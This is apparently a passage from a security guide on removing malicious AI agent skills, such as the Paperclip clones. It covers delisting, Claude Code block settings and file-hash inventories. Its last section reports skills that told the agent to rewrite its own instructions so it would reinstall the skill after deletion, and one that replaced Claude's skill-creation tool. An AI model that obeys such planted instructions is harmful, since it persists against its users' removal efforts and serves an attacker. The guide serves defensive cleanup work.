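Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises Anthropic for this, pointing out that Enterprise plans start at 20 seats, so a ten-person company would pay for twice as many as it needs. The price complaint is fair. But the owner of a Team plan can require a review of everything members publish, so Novaknown goes too far in saying that a Team company can enforce nothing except turning off skill creation. The review setting is free and probably worth more to a small company than the scan.

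### Withdrawing a version, a skill or a publisher

When a registry delists a skill, new users can no longer find it, but existing copies keep working. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the Paperclip clones within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that users still had to remove their own copies, just as TrojanPony's files remained in 487 repositories after the original account was gone.

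A client therefore needs a block list to check installed skills against. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has one for its extensions. According to Novaknown, once Microsoft blocks a malicious extension, the editor uninstalls it from users' machines.

Claude Code lets a catalogue's maintainers do something similar for their own entries. They delete the plugin's entry and map its old name to `null`:

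```json
"renames": {
  "invoice-parser": null
}
```

The next time an employee starts Claude Code, version 2.1.193 or later removes the plugin from their settings and notifies them. If administrators enabled the plugin through central settings, they have to remove it there themselves. According to Anthropic, removing the whole marketplace also uninstalls its plugins, but that includes every other approved plugin in it.

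The team also has to decide how much to withdraw:

| What to withdraw | When | What to block |
|---|---|---|
| One version | A single release is faulty or malicious | Its commit and fingerprint |
| A skill | Every version is unsafe, or nobody maintains it | The repository's number and all known fingerprints |
| A publisher | The account is hostile, or a stranger controls it | The owner's number and everything from that account |

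Blocking only the files of July 11 would have been dangerous with Paperclip, because a company could then have accepted the attacker's next version. However, one accidental bug in invoice-parser is no reason to remove Acme's other tools. When an attacker steals a good developer's account, the company can suspend the publisher, keep using versions it reviewed before the theft, and lift the suspension after the developer has recovered the account and explained what happened.

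In Claude Code, an administrator can block every marketplace under one GitHub account by adding an entry such as `untrusted-org/*` to the `blockedMarketplaces` setting. The rule only blocks marketplaces, so a permitted marketplace can still list a plugin from that account. To withdraw a publisher, the team also has to search its own marketplace for the account's name.

### Finding the copies

The company can remove only the copies it knows about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, notes that skills arrive in a folder on a developer's machine without any central record or security alert. Claude's inventory page helps track skills in the company's account. For skills that users made themselves, it lists names and sharing status but doesn't include the files.

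Names are a poor way to search, because a copy can have a new name and an innocent skill can have the same one. A better inventory records the digest of every file, together with the machine and the date. On Linux, a nightly script could start like this:

```
find ~/.claude/skills ~/.claude/plugins -type f -print0 |
  LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > "$(hostname)-$(date +%F).txt"
```

It should also cover the skill folders inside projects and those of any other clients in use. Zenity Labs published the digests of the malicious files, so the team could look for one of the Paperclip setup files across all the lists:

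```
grep 2c90c6b86d9921603d9028093c27cf3a44b9080c06922b228187899366dd4dc8 *.txt
```

The attacker put an identical file in seven places, so searching for one digest finds all seven copies, even if someone has renamed the skill or an installer has altered its SKILL.md. Zenity Labs lists two other versions of the setup file, so the team needs to search for all three digests. The team should also search file contents for the attacker's domain to catch edited copies.

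Old lists are worth keeping. An employee who deleted the skill on July 25 no longer has the malicious file on disk in August, but the list from July 20 shows that it was there.

Deleting a malicious skill may not remove it permanently or undo its changes. Zenity found one skill that told the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it, and another that replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills. The team should therefore check the agent's settings and instruction files as well as the skill folders. If the malicious program ran, Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and the machine as compromised. If the company can't rule out that the program ran, it should replace every password and key the program could have read.
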